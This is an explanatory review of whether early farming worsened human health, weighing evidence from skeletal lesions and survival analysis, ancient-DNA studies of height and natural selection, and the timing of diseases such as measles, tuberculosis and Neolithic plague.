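Archaeologists can check whether a lesion marked frail people by comparing how long people with and without it lived. They start with everyone who lived past the age when the lesion forms, because children who died earlier had no chance to develop it. Then they calculate what share of the people in each group who reached a given age died before the next.

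Suppose 100 people with enamel defects and 100 without are alive at 15. Of those with defects, 30 die before 30, and half of the remaining 70 die before 45, so 35% live to 45. Of those without defects, 15 die before 30, and 40% of the remaining 85 die before 45, so 51% live to 45. The Kaplan–Meier method repeats this calculation at every recorded age at death and plots the share of each group still alive as a falling curve. A hazard model estimates how much a defect multiplies the risk of dying at a given age. In this example, people with defects have twice the risk of dying before 30 and 1.25 times the risk between 30 and 45.

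Real cemeteries have given varied results. Reitsema and McIlvaine report that Jeremy Wilson found a higher risk of death at all ages among people with enamel defects in the prehistoric American Midwest. McFadden, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Optimism to Opportunity*, review several more cases:

- O'Donnell and Moes found that Ancestral Puebloans with enamel defects on their canines had a higher risk of death.
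- In medieval London, DeWitte found that people with active bone-surface lesions tended to die younger than their peers, while people with healed ones lived longer.
- O'Donnell found a similar difference for porous cranial lesions, where active lesions went with earlier death than healed lesions or none.
- Among children and adolescents in medieval Ireland, Wyatt and colleagues found that those with more skeletal markers survived longer.

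So it matters whether a lesion has healed, because a person with an active lesion died while still ill or soon after, whereas a person with a healed one recovered. Many older comparisons of foragers and farmers count both kinds together.

Adding up markers has the same problem. Marklein and Crews scored medieval Londoners on 13 skeletal markers, with one point for each sign of frailty. Later work found a higher risk of death among adults at both ends of the scale. The lowest scorers apparently included some people so frail that they died before their bones could react. Yaussy and colleagues therefore build an index only from the markers that are associated with earlier death in the cemetery under study. This makes the index more reliable within one site, but different sites may need different indexes, so archaeologists cannot simply compare a forager cemetery's score with a farming one's.

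Survival analysis can show that people with a lesion died early, as they did at Dickson Mounds, but it cannot show how many children died before they could form one. Even if the lesion carriers in group B died ten years younger than their neighbours, group B would still have lost fewer children than group A.

### Porous lesions in living people

Until recently, nobody had looked systematically for porous cranial lesions in a living population. *Childhood skeletal lesions common in prehistory are present in living forager-farmers*, by Amy Anderson and colleagues, reports such a search among the Tsimane of the Bolivian Amazon. The Tsimane fish, hunt and grow starchy crops, and have little access to modern medicine. Infections are common, and nearly a quarter of people die before adulthood.

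Anderson and colleagues examined CT scans of the heads of 375 adults, nearly all aged 40 or over. They found lesions in the skull vault in 12.3% of people and in the eye sockets in 6%. Only five people had both, which suggests that archaeologists should not treat the two as one condition. These rates are minimums, because the scans could not show the finest holes. The lesions still occur today, at rates within the range that archaeologists find in ancient skeletons.

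The researchers then compared people with and without lesions, using medical records and blood tests from up to two decades of visits. People with eye-socket lesions seemed to have weaker immune systems. They had 31% fewer B cells, which make antibodies, and 49% fewer of the T cells that respond to unfamiliar infections. But only seven people with these lesions had taken those tests, and the B-cell difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 52%.

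The link with tuberculosis is weaker still. People with eye-socket lesions had 2.4 times the odds of ever having been diagnosed with it, but this estimate rests on four cases, and its plausible range runs from 0.61 (lower odds) to 7.7. The paper's abstract lists higher tuberculosis risk among its findings without mentioning this uncertainty. Eye-socket lesions did not clearly predict other respiratory infections, and vault lesions did not predict any of the health measures.

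Eye-socket lesions were also less common among older people, with the odds falling by about 7% for each year of age, or roughly half over a decade. This could be because people with the lesions died sooner, because the lesions slowly healed, or because the bone of the eye socket thinned with age and became harder to scan. The survivor problem also applies to this living sample, since everyone in it had already lived to about 40 and any children whom the underlying illness killed are missing.

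Neither lesion predicted haemoglobin, the protein in red blood cells that doctors measure to diagnose anaemia. One person had the expanded marrow that doctors regard as a sure sign of severe childhood anaemia, yet had normal haemoglobin as an adult. Archaeologists therefore have no good reason to read these lesions as a sign that an adult was anaemic. Childhood anaemia may still cause them. Many Tsimane children are anaemic, and the researchers did not expect adult blood tests to detect anaemia from at least 30 years earlier.

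Even when a lesion's cause is known, counting it can give a misleading estimate of how many people had the disease. Yaussy and colleagues cite Smith-Guzmán, who tested skeletal lesions against cases of malaria-related anaemia. The best marker was small holes in the spine, which appeared in 89% of people with the condition and 18% of people without it. If 10% of a population had the anaemia, about a quarter would have the holes, and only about a third of those people would have the anaemia. Most of the other markers, including eye-socket lesions, missed more cases.

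Even anaemia is only a rough guide to how well a person is doing. Reitsema and McIlvaine describe research by Piperata and colleagues among living people, in which anaemia tended to go with poverty, lower capacity for work and worse self-rated health. But people varied widely on these measures, whether or not they were anaemic.

### How researchers now handle the paradox

Other scholars have cited the 1992 article more than 2,500 times, but often without changing their methods. McFadden and colleagues call it a "tip of the hat" when researchers mention the paradox as a limitation and then read lesions as poor health anyway. Researchers also tend to bring up the paradox when a result surprises them and leave it out when lesions and early death go together as expected. This matters for studies of farming because, for decades, researchers expected to find that farmers looked sicker. Comparing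 groups, as some researchers do instead, does not cancel out the bias if the groups differ in how many people survive illness, as foragers and farmers may have.

McFadden and colleagues place more hope in agent-based models, which are computer simulations of many individuals who each follow simple rules. A researcher gives each simulated person a level of frailty, exposes some of them to illness, and sets rules for who dies and who forms a lesion. The researcher then analyses the simulated dead as if they came from a real cemetery. Because the researcher already knows how healthy the simulated population was, they can see any mistake in the analysis. Running the model thousands of times with different values shows which hidden differences substantially distort the result.

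Anderson and DeWitte (2026), in *Known unknowns and the osteological paradox*, use a model of this kind to map the effects of hidden variables and check the accuracy of the field's statistical methods. This could show, for instance, how much better farmers' survival would have to be to reverse the meaning of a given rise in lesions, but not whether farmers did survive better. Quite different histories can produce the same cemetery, and researchers can test only the histories they build into a simulation. McFadden and colleagues therefore recommend building several rival models and combining them with other evidence, such as ancient DNA and bone chemistry. They are optimistic about the field's future, but they mostly propose further work and report no new result about early farmers.

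### What lesion counts can establish about early farmers

If 80% of the adults in a farming village have enamel defects, at least 80% of them were ill or hungry at some point in childhood. If the same troubles also killed children, the share of all children who suffered them was higher still. High counts of such lesions are therefore good evidence that early farmers' children were often ill or hungry, although many of the episodes may have been short. Low counts among foragers are much weaker evidence of easy childhoods, because the children who fell ill or went hungry may have died before adulthood.

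The larger the difference in skeletal damage between two groups, the more deaths are needed to explain it by survival alone. At Dickson Mounds, enamel defects rose from 45% of foragers to 80% of farmers. Suppose farming improved survival but brought no extra illness. If illness struck 800 of every 1,000 children in both groups and no farmer's child died of it, 80% of adult farmers would have defects. For only 45% of adult foragers to have them, about 636 of the 800 sick forager children would have to die. If some farmers' children also died of the illness, the number for foragers would have to be higher.

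That is hard to believe, so better survival probably does not explain the whole of such a rise. But the sample of foragers is small, and the true share with defects could be as high as about 66%. In that case, 412 deaths would be enough to explain the rise. That would be well above the rate at which Tsimane children die today, but it is not impossible.

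## Ancient human DNA on height and adaptation to farming

Europe's early farmers were on average shorter than the foragers before them, but most were not descended from those foragers. Migrants from Anatolia, in what is now Turkey, brought farming to Europe. About 80% of the ancestry of the mixed population that followed came from these farmers, according to *Local ancestry inference identifies robust evidence of selection in Neolithic Europe* (Mies and Mathieson, 2026). The drop in height could therefore reflect hungrier and sicker childhoods, the arrival of people whose genes made them shorter, or both. DNA from the skeletons can help separate these explanations, but so far only roughly.

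### How a polygenic score works

A polygenic score predicts a trait such as height by adding up the effects of many genetic variants. To estimate those effects, researchers measure hundreds of thousands of living people and test, one variant at a time, whether carriers are taller or shorter. A single variant typically changes height by only 1 or 2 mm, as Cox, Ruff and colleagues (2019) explain in *Genetic contributions to variation in human stature in prehistoric Europe*. Someone with two copies of a variant that adds 2 mm per copy and one copy of a variant that subtracts 1 mm scores +3 mm on those two variants. If farmers fell further short of their predicted heights than foragers did, something in their upbringing probably held back their growth.

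In living people of European ancestry, such scores can explain 30% or more of the variation in height. In the ancient Europeans whom Marciniak and colleagues studied, the score explained only 8%. Heights in that sample had a standard deviation of about 6.5 cm within each sex, and the standard deviation among people with identical scores would still have been about 6.2 cm. Genes account for around 80% of the variation in height in many modern populations, so the score misses most of the genetic influence. Ancient DNA is full of gaps, and variants identified in living Europeans predict height less well in people only distantly related to them.

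Scores can also be biased. If people in one part of a country eat better as children and also share more of a certain ancestry, variants common in that ancestry will appear to make people tall. The error for each variant is tiny, but the errors are in the same direction, so they add up. In 2017, *The population genomics of archaeological transition in west Iberia* reported that Europe's foragers were genetically tall and that genetic height fell sharply with farming. In 2019, *Polygenic adaptation on height is overestimated due to uncorrected stratification* showed that the differences in scores between ancient European populations shrank greatly when the scores were based on a more uniform group of living people.

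Comparing siblings is a stricter method, because siblings share a home and parents but inherit different variants by chance. In *Socio-cultural practices may have affected sex differences in stature*, Cox, Nicklisch and colleagues calculated genetic height scores for European foragers using both ordinary and sibling data. The foragers scored lower than the farmers with ordinary data, but higher with sibling data and one common way of combining the variants. Because the ranking reversed, these scores are weak evidence about which population was genetically taller.

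### Two studies of European farmers

Marciniak and colleagues had bones and DNA from each of 167 people. They fitted a line relating height to polygenic score across the whole sample and measured how far each person was above or below it. The 23 foragers were on average 1.96 cm taller than expected from their scores, and the 46 Neolithic people were 1.87 cm shorter, a gap of 3.82 cm (the averages are rounded). If there were no real difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 4% of the time (P = 0.040). The gap is nearly as large as the 4 cm drop in height estimated from the bones alone, so adjusting for the score removed very little of the drop.

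Because the score misses so many genes, the researchers also adjusted for four measures of each person's overall ancestry. The gap shrank to 2.82 cm and was no longer statistically significant (P = 0.12). Judging by the published averages and spreads, the farmers could plausibly have been from 6.4 cm shorter to 0.7 cm taller than the foragers, relative to their expected heights. That range includes no effect and the original 3.82 cm gap.

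Marciniak and colleagues call this adjustment for ancestry an overcorrection because the ancestry measures and the score partly reflect the same genes. Farming and farmer ancestry reached Europe together, so adjusting for ancestry may also remove some of the effect of farming.

The adjustment had a larger effect on the recovery after the Neolithic. Compared with later Europeans, Neolithic people were 2.21 cm shorter than expected before the adjustment, but only 0.38 cm shorter after it. Much of the apparent recovery may therefore reflect the genes of new migrants rather than better childhood conditions. Herders from the steppe north of the Black Sea spread into Europe around 5,000 years ago and may have brought genetic variants for tallness. *The selection landscape and genetic legacy of ancient Eurasians* also links the height difference between northern and southern Europe to steppe ancestry.

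A larger study has since found a smaller Neolithic drop in height. Micó Pérez, Oliart Caravatti and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of ancestry, agriculture, and lactase persistence on the stature of prehistoric Europeans*, compared thigh bones and DNA from 659 people. Neolithic people were only modestly shorter than people of the Mesolithic, the last period of foraging before farming, and genes explained at least part of the difference. In a commentary, Rubio Araúna (2025), in *Human evolution*, attributes the drop "mainly" to changes in ancestry, a stronger claim than the study's "at least partly".

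| | Marciniak and colleagues | Micó Pérez and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People | 167, from Europe | 659, from western Eurasia |
| Measure of height | Height estimated from limb bones | Length of the thigh bone |
| Foragers compared with farmers | Upper Palaeolithic and Mesolithic | Mesolithic |
| Source of polygenic score | Living Europeans | Living Europeans and East Asians |
| Variation the score explains | 8% | Up to 10% |
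| Neolithic people compared with foragers | 3.82 cm shorter than expected, or 2.82 cm after adjustment for ancestry | Modestly shorter, at least partly because of genes |

The choice of foragers also matters because Europeans had been getting shorter long before farming. Eight of Marciniak and colleagues' 23 foragers lived in the Upper Palaeolithic. According to Cox, Ruff and colleagues, men averaged about 174 cm more than 25,000 years ago but only about 164 cm in the Mesolithic. The Neolithic men in Marciniak and colleagues' sample averaged 164.5 cm, almost the same, though the samples differ.

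Scores from East Asia are also a useful check, because if ancestry and upbringing are correlated in Europe, they are unlikely to be correlated in the same way in East Asia.

Cox, Ruff and colleagues had already found no clear change in skeletal or genetic height between the Mesolithic and Neolithic. They used 1,159 skeletons and 1,071 genomes. Only 12 people were in both sets, so they could compare averages but not individuals. Samantha Cox and Iain Mathieson worked on this study and the 2025 one, so the two are not fully independent.

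The newer study deserves more weight because it has four times as many people and uses foragers closer in time to the farmers. European farmers were probably slightly shorter than the last foragers, and poor childhood conditions may explain some of the difference. Marciniak and colleagues cite older studies from western Europe in which early farming women were about 8 cm shorter and men 14 cm shorter. Those differences are no longer good evidence of worse health, because the studies did not account for ancestry.

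Ancestry is a weaker objection where local foragers took up farming themselves, as they seem to have done at Dickson Mounds. It also has less bearing on enamel defects, since genes for height do not cause them. But these defects are not closely related to height. In Marciniak and colleagues' sample, 7 of 25 Neolithic people had them, compared with 13 of 17 people in the Bronze Age, when Europeans were taller. Relative to their expected heights, people with at least one skeletal stress marker were less than 1 cm shorter than people with none, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

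### Short women in northern farming villages

An average for all farmers can obscure regional differences. Cox, Nicklisch and colleagues studied some of central Europe's first farmers, who lived between 7,700 and 6,900 years ago. Women in the north had thigh bones about 2 cm shorter than women further south, which corresponds to roughly 5 cm of height. Men's thigh bones did not differ significantly between the regions. Polygenic scores for height were the same in both regions and both sexes, so genes probably don't explain the women's difference.

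Men's thigh bones were 14% longer than women's in the north, compared with 9% in southern central Europe, 11% in the Balkans and 5% around the Mediterranean. In most living populations, men are 6% to 8% taller than women. In Europeans of the past century, the male-to-female ratio for thigh bone length is within about 1% of the ratio for height.

Life was probably harder in the north. Wheat and barley grew less well there, and chemical traces in the bones suggest that people ate less protein, though climate and manuring can produce similar traces. More than half of the northerners had enamel defects, compared with about a fifth of the southerners. Men and women had these defects equally often, but the defects were associated with significantly shorter thigh bones only in women. Hardship usually stunts boys more than girls, so the researchers suspect that families gave boys more food or care,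 which let them catch up after illness. They note that height differences between the sexes as large as 10% occur today in India and the United Arab Emirates, where many parents prefer sons.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. When compared directly, the effect of enamel defects did not differ significantly between men and women (P = 0.072), and the dietary evidence comes from adult ribs, which cannot show what children ate. Other chemical evidence suggests that women moved to their husbands' villages more often than men moved to their wives', so some of the short women may have grown up elsewhere. The study also has no height data from local foragers, so it can't show that farming introduced the preference for sons. It does show that a region's women could be short for their time while its men were of normal height.

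### Genes for milk, starch and fat

Ancient DNA also shows which gene variants became more common after diets changed. In *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026) searched the DNA of 15,836 ancient people for variants whose frequency kept moving in one direction by more than population mixture could explain. They found 479 places in the genome where natural selection had very probably acted, nearly all within the last 10,000 years. A copy of the favoured variant typically raised the number of surviving children by about 0.86%.

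Mixture between populations can easily be mistaken for selection. Earlier studies had reported 38 signals of selection outside the main cluster of immune genes, but 20 of them did not meet the new study's threshold, in most cases apparently because mixture had produced the signal.

The best-known case is lactase persistence, the ability to keep making lactase, the enzyme that digests milk sugar, after childhood. Most people make much less lactase as adults. Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson (2026) report in *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA* that in Europe, selection for the main persistence variant was strong until about 100 generations ago and then faded.

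In Micó Pérez and colleagues' sample, the lactase persistence variant was associated with a height increase of 0.20 standard deviations, or about 1.3 cm if one standard deviation was 6.5 cm. It has no such association today, probably because milk helped children who were short of food to grow, whereas most children in rich countries now have enough to eat without it. *Dairying and the evolution and consequences of lactase persistence in humans* makes the related argument that milk boosted growth in regions where farming had stunted it. If so, part of the later recovery in height came from a genetic change that made milk more useful as a food.

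Amylase, an enzyme in saliva, begins the digestion of starch, and people carry different numbers of copies of its gene. Some foragers had extra copies long before farming, so extra copies are not by themselves evidence of adaptation to crops, even though they would seem useful on a diet of cereals. Scans such as Akbari and colleagues' cover single-letter changes and short insertions and deletions in DNA, but not the number of copies of a whole gene.

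The evidence is better for two neighbouring genes, *FADS1* and *FADS2*, which help the body make long-chain fatty acids. Meat and fish contain these fatty acids, but people who eat mostly plants have to make more of their own. Colbran and colleagues found selection for the more active version of *FADS1* in both Europe and East Asia. The strength of selection stayed at around 1% in Europe but increased over time in East Asia.

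Mies and Mathieson tested these genes in another way. Neolithic Europeans of mixed descent inherited some stretches of DNA from farmers and others from foragers. If one stretch came from farmers much more often than the rest of the genome did, the farmers' version probably helped people to survive or have children. The researchers applied seven methods to 176 genomes and found an excess of farmer DNA at *FADS1* and *FADS2*. They found the same excess in a second set of 378 people and a weaker one in a third set of 1,121.

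However, the variant's frequency rose by 23 percentage points, while the shift in ancestry would predict a rise of only 3. Most of the increase seems to have happened among people with the same ancestry at that place in the genome, unless the methods underestimate the shift. *The selection landscape and genetic legacy of ancient Eurasians* also reports that selection on these genes began earlier than researchers had thought, so farming may not have started it.

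The same tests cast doubt on the well-known claim that local foragers' genes protected people against local infections. Earlier studies inferred this from extra forager ancestry in the HLA region, the main cluster of immune genes. Mies and Mathieson also found this excess, but its size depended on the method. The excess was also high in people with less than 10% forager ancestry, who mostly lived soon after the populations began to mix, before selection had much time to act. They conclude that the methods probably misidentify ancestry in this region.

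### A gene that protects against stomach bugs

The gene *FUT2* encodes an enzyme that helps put certain sugars on the gut lining. Noroviruses and rotaviruses, which cause vomiting and diarrhoea, use these sugars to infect cells. A common variant disables the enzyme. Nordgren, Ågren and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Selection of a Virus-Protective FUT2 Variant Following the Transition to Agriculture*, exposed gut tissue grown from three people's cells to viruses. Norovirus did not multiply in tissue with two copies of the disabling variant, and rotavirus multiplied much less. One copy gave no protection, and a third virus, sapovirus, infected all the tissue.

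The variant was almost absent from Europe before 8,000 years ago and made up 37% of copies of the gene by 6,000 years ago. At that frequency, about one person in seven would have two copies and be protected. Most of the rise came from migration rather than selection. Early farmers already had the variant at a frequency of about 31%, and they largely replaced foragers who had almost none.

The evidence for selection comes from a later, smaller rise in the variant's frequency, from 31% to 39% over about 100 generations. Nordgren and colleagues calculated that chance alone would rarely produce this rise (P = 0.0089), but they treated the starting figure of 31% as exact. It comes from only 30 people, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 51%. The farmers could therefore have arrived with a frequency of 39%, in which case there would be no rise to explain. Selection is still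 plausible because the variant protects against common infections that spread easily in villages, but the evidence is weaker than the P-value suggests.

East Asia has a different *FUT2* variant that protects against the same viruses. Its frequency began to rise significantly only about 2,000 years ago, some 6,000 years after farming began there. If infection drove that rise, the cause was probably something that came after farming, such as denser populations or diseases brought by trade.

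### What selection implies about welfare

A variant spreads through selection because people without it die younger or have fewer children. If an infection kills 1% of unprotected children and no protected ones, it kills 90 of every 10,000 children when one in ten is protected, 50 when half are, and 10 when nine in ten are. Later generations therefore lose fewer children to the infection, but the change is slow. If protection passed simply from parent to child, the protected share would take about 220 generations, or more than 6,000 years, to rise from a tenth to a half. Farmers in the first centuries would have gained almost nothing, unless their ancestors already carried the variant.

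Strong selection after farming began is a sign that something was killing people or leaving them with fewer surviving children. *Ancient DNA reveals that natural selection has upregulated the immune system* describes infectious disease in western Eurasia during this period as a growing and highly lethal burden. Akbari and colleagues found that selection on traits related to blood, immunity and inflammation was significantly stronger in the Bronze Age than before farming. This is consistent with disease getting worse, but the Bronze Age began thousands of years after farming did, so the increase may have had more to do with larger populations or herding.

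However, selection reflects only relative reproductive success. The lactase variant could have spread because milk gave its carriers more surviving children, even if people without it lived just as well as their forager ancestors. Selection also provides no evidence of suffering that doesn't lower fitness, which may include years of back pain after a person's children have grown up.

Some of the variants that spread also did harm. People with the disabled *FUT2* gene have more gallstones and duodenal ulcers. Akbari and colleagues found that a major genetic risk factor for coeliac disease, in which gluten from wheat and barley damages the gut, rose in frequency from almost nothing to about 20% over the last 4,000 years. Two copies make a person 19 times as susceptible. The researchers think the variant probably spread because it protected against an infection. If so, it helped people survive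 a worse disease but made them more likely to fall ill from wheat, even though their populations had eaten it for thousands of years.

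## Infectious disease in settled and herding populations

Natural selection on immune genes suggests that infections killed many people in the millennia after farming began, but it rarely shows which diseases were responsible. Microbial DNA from ancient teeth and bones can sometimes identify them. This DNA evidence partly supports the popular view that farming brought our plagues, though most of them came thousands of years after the first farms.

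Much of the popular account comes from Jared Diamond's *Guns, Germs, and Steel*. In passages reproduced in Rollins College's *Population density as a factor in crowd disease*, Diamond writes that diseases such as measles could have arisen only in large, dense populations, which began to build up with farming about 10,000 years ago and grew faster with cities. Other writers date the diseases themselves to the start of farming. *Pandemic Legion History More Complex than Previously Thought* (Tournier, 2020) corrects a scientific article that did this for measles, smallpox and tuberculosis. Measles and smallpox probably emerged much later, and people had tuberculosis before they farmed.

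### Waste, rodents and livestock

Foragers who move camp leave their waste behind. As McCombie points out, settling down put people in constant contact with it, so worm eggs and gut bacteria could pass from faeces into food and water. This can happen without crops or livestock. Among the Agta of the Philippines, foragers who settle have more infections. The dung in the floors and walls of Çatalhöyük suggests that early farmers were exposed in the same way.

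Stored grain attracts mice and rats, which carry diseases such as leptospirosis. People can catch it from water or soil contaminated with animal urine. *The spatiotemporal distribution of human pathogens in ancient Eurasia* (Sikora, Canteri and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in a person who lived in Sweden about 5,600 years ago. But the bacteria in that case belonged to a species now found mainly in cattle, and the species that spreads mostly through contaminated surroundings became common only in the Viking Age. Rats' fleas can also carry plague, but early plague bacteria lacked a gene that helps them survive in a flea's gut. Rodents in grain stores are therefore a plausible source of disease for early farmers, but there is little direct evidence that they made people ill.

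An infection that passes from animals to people is a zoonosis. Foragers could catch one when they butchered game, but herders lived beside their animals, milked them and helped them give birth. Brucellosis, a zoonosis from livestock, causes long bouts of fever. *Probing the zooarchaeological record across time and space for ancient pathogen DNA* (Runge, Light-Maka and colleagues, 2026) cites the discovery of the brucellosis bacterium in a sheep that died about 8,000 years ago.

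### Why measles needs a large population

A crowd disease is an infection that dies out unless a large, connected population keeps supplying new hosts. In measles, the best-studied example, symptoms begin about eight days after infection, and the person is then infectious for about five days and afterwards immune for life (Conlan and Grenfell 2007, *Seasonality and the persistence and invasion of measles*). No animal population sustains the virus, so it must infect a new person roughly every two weeks.

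Suppose a village of 3,000 people has 120 births a year and every child eventually catches measles. If the cases were spread evenly, about four children would have the virus at any one time, and it would die out as soon as those four happened not to pass it on. A city of 300,000 with the same birth rate would have about 430 cases at a time, so the virus would be much less likely to die out. Measles actually comes in waves, which makes it harder for the virus to last, because an epidemic infects most people who are not immune and leaves few new hosts until more children are born.

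The statistician M. S. Bartlett studied this problem in British and American cities in the 1950s and concluded that measles would die out in any city with fewer than about 250,000 to 300,000 people. But travellers can bring the virus back before anyone notices that it has gone. Travellers reintroduce it less often on islands, so Black (1966), in *Measles Endemicity in Insular Populations*, examined monthly case reports from 19 island communities from 1949 to 1964. The table shows seven of these communities.

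| Island or group | Population | Children reaching age one each year | Months with measles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawaii | 550,000 | 16,700 | 100% |
| Fiji | 346,000 | 13,400 | 64% |
| Iceland | 160,000 | 4,490 | 61% |
| Tonga | 57,000 | 2,040 | 12% |
| St Helena | 5,000 | 116 | 4% |
| Niue | 4,700 | 225 | 5% |
| Falkland Islands | 2,500 | 43 | 0% |

Only Hawaii had measles continuously, and even there frequent travel may have hidden some gaps. Among islands with similar populations, epidemics ended sooner where people lived closer together, because the virus ran out of new hosts sooner. Black thought measles might persist in a scattered population of 200,000, but probably not in a smaller one.

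High birth rates, which early farmers probably had, lower the population measles needs to keep circulating. In Conlan and Grenfell's simulations, 40 or more births a year per thousand people could halve this threshold, though it would still be above 100,000. Measles would also have had to keep circulating after its first epidemic. When it reached the Faroe Islands in 1846, Fiji in 1875 and Greenland in 1951, it infected nearly everyone within months and left too few people to infect for it to keep spreading.

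A village of a few thousand people therefore could not have sustained measles alone. Even Çatalhöyük, with at most 8,000 inhabitants, was closer in size to Niue than to Tonga. A network of villages might have sustained the virus, since *Persistence in Epidemic Metapopulations* reports that measles persists better where more people migrate. Black considered this unlikely in prehistory, because when measles first reached the Americas, it affected one area at a time rather than sweeping across them.

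Some infections can persist in small groups. Chickenpox can survive among fewer than 1,000 people because the virus lies dormant in the body and can become active again years later.

### Measles, tuberculosis and cattle

The closest known relative of measles is rinderpest, a now-eradicated cattle disease. Düx, Lequime and colleagues (2020), in *Measles virus and rinderpest virus divergence dated to the sixth century BCE*, sequenced a measles virus from 1912 and used it to help estimate how fast the virus changes. They then calculated when the two viruses separated from the genetic differences between them. Their average estimate was 528 BCE, with a plausible range from 1174 BCE to 165 CE. The date of separation is the earliest that measles could have become established in people, but it may have done so later.

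Such dates depend heavily on the model. Furuse, Suzuki and Oshitani (2010), in *Origin of measles virus*, had put the split in the 11th or 12th century CE. Clark and Sinn (2026), in *Three paradoxical paradigms of measles virus*, still use the newer date, which fits the growth of cities large enough to sustain the disease. Even 1174 BCE is more than 8,000 years after people in the Fertile Crescent began to cultivate cereals, so measles cannot explain the poor health of the first farmers.

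The simplest explanation of the genetic evidence is that people gave tuberculosis to animals, though it was once a standard example of a disease that farmers caught from cattle. The cattle bacterium, *Mycobacterium bovis*, has about 60,000 fewer DNA letters than the human one. *Host–pathogen coevolution in human tuberculosis* explains that these bacteria hardly ever acquire DNA from each other, so the cattle form must have lost those stretches. The human form still has them, so it cannot descend from the cattle form. The strains found in animals also form a single branch within the family tree of human strains.

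The date when people first caught tuberculosis is less certain. One study's estimate of about 70,000 years ago is weak because the study used the dates of human migrations to calibrate the bacterium's family tree, then took the match with those migrations as support, which *The Evolution of Molecular Clocks* calls largely circular. *Origin, Spread and Demography of the Mycobacterium tuberculosis Complex* arrives at 40,000 years ago by another method, while *A seventeenth-century Mycobacterium tuberculosis genome supports a Neolithic emergence* favours a much later date. If the later date is right, tuberculosis could have spread with farming even though it did not come from cattle.

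### Animal infections in ancient DNA

Sikora and colleagues looked for microbes in DNA from 1,313 people who lived in Eurasia over the past 37,000 years. They compared the DNA fragments with known genomes, kept those with the chemical damage typical of ancient DNA, and sorted the microbes by where they usually live, such as soil, the human mouth or animals. The earliest zoonoses (diseases that pass from animals to people) they found date to about 6,500 years ago. Zoonoses became more common from about 6,000 years ago and peaked around 5,000 years ago.

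The earliest zoonoses in the study date from some 5,000 years after cultivation began in the Fertile Crescent. The gap may be partly geographical, since many of the remains come from places that farming reached late. One of the earliest cases was a Danish forager who lived about 6,400 years ago and had a gut infection that people usually catch from contaminated meat.

The method also misses many infections, because teeth and bones mostly preserve microbes that were plentiful in the blood. Other researchers who tested known victims of medieval plague found its DNA in 37% of teeth but only 5.7% of bones. In the Eurasian study, 86% of the samples were bones from around the inner ear. The study had no data on RNA viruses, such as measles and influenza. It found no tuberculosis and could not reliably identify brucellosis, although sheep had carried brucellosis about 1,500 years before the earliest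 zoonosis the study detected. Eske Willerslev, who led the research, says more carefully in a University of Cambridge statement that the new era of disease began "at least 6,500 years ago".

Even so, the later rise in zoonoses is probably real. Most other groups of microbes, including those of the mouth and soil, appear throughout the 37,000 years, so poor preservation of older DNA is unlikely to fully explain the rise.

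The cause of the rise is harder to establish. Plague and louse-borne relapsing fever were more common further east, where many of the samples come from steppe herders. The peak also coincides with their migration into Europe. Sikora and colleagues suggest that the herders had some immunity and brought epidemics that emptied land for them to settle. This is speculative, because the study measured how often infections appear in the dead, not how many people died of them. The timing of the rise fits the spread of large-scale herding better than the start of farming.

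Animal bones could show which infections livestock carried. Runge and colleagues tested 346 bones and teeth from 34 sites, the oldest from about 4650 to 4350 BCE, and found 116 traces of 29 kinds of bacteria. Many of these bacteria are usually harmless, but four samples, three from sheep and one from a dog, contained *Salmonella enterica*, which can cause food poisoning or more serious disease in people. The researchers found bacteria in 44 of the 188 damaged bones and in none of the 27 undamaged ones. Because they chose bones with signs of disease, the results cannot show how common infection was in ordinary herds. More than half of the positive samples came from a single Bronze Age site in Uzbekistan. The study shows that livestock carried bacteria dangerous to people, but it provides no evidence of transmission and does not cover the first few thousand years of herding.

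### Plague in Neolithic Scandinavia

The population of much of northern and western Europe seems to have fallen between about 5,300 and 4,900 years ago. Archaeologists find fewer human remains from those centuries, and people stopped building large stone tombs. Some researchers blame failing agriculture and others blame plague.

In *Repeated plague infections across six generations of Neolithic Farmers* (2024), Seersholm, Sjögren and colleagues tested 108 people from nine Scandinavian tombs and found plague in 18 (17%). If early plague is as hard to detect in teeth as medieval plague, the true share could be about 46%. At one Swedish tomb, where they reconstructed a six-generation family tree, plague struck three times in about 120 years. The third strain appeared only in the last two generations of one branch of the family, which may have died out because of it.

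There are also good reasons to doubt that plague caused the wider decline. The family survived the first outbreak, and somebody lived to bury the victims of later ones. The ages of the dead do not suggest a catastrophe. A later form of plague was widespread in Eurasia for more than 2,000 years without much effect on Bronze Age population size.

Evidence from foragers has since made it more likely that early plague was deadly. Macleod, Seersholm and colleagues (2026), in *Lethal plague outbreaks in Lake Baikal hunter-gatherers 5,500 years ago*, found plague in 18 of 46 people from four cemeteries in Siberia. At the two cemeteries with the most cases, unusually many of the dead were children, many of them about 8 to 11 years old. In one grave, three young girls who were probably close relatives all had plague. These people had no livestock and probably caught the disease from marmots, which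 they may have hunted for meat and fur.

The Siberian outbreaks weaken the claim that plague needed farming or dense settlement. They are compatible with the population threshold for measles, because plague persists in wild rodents and can return after it dies out in people. At Lake Baikal it returned several centuries later, probably from animals. A small group can suffer a deadly epidemic even if it has too few people to keep the infection going.

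A tomb near Paris gives less support to the idea that plague caused the decline. Seersholm, Ramsøe and colleagues (2026), in *Population discontinuity in the Paris Basin*, found plague in only 3 of 74 people buried there just before the decline, and these three were not concentrated in the last generations. Many of the dead were young, which suggests a disaster, though rapid population growth could also produce this pattern. Burials then stopped, forest grew back in the region, and a largely different population later reused the tomb. The researchers think disease and environmental problems both contributed. Plague victims may have been left unburied or buried elsewhere, so the low count does not rule out an epidemic, but the evidence that plague alone caused the decline is weak.

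### Which diseases followed farming, and when

Foragers had serious infections before farming reached them. Sikora and colleagues found hepatitis B in a Siberian forager who lived about 9,800 years ago and diphtheria in one from Russia about 11,200 years ago.

For the first few thousand years of farming, the popular account is most convincing on gut infections and parasites, which settled life helped to spread whether or not people farmed. By about 8,000 years ago, people were also at risk of catching brucellosis from livestock, though nobody knows how many did. The evidence for a broader rise in infections caught from animals is good from about 6,500 years ago, and strongest for the herding societies of 5,000 years ago. Measles emerged later, in the age of cities, probably within the last 3,200 years.

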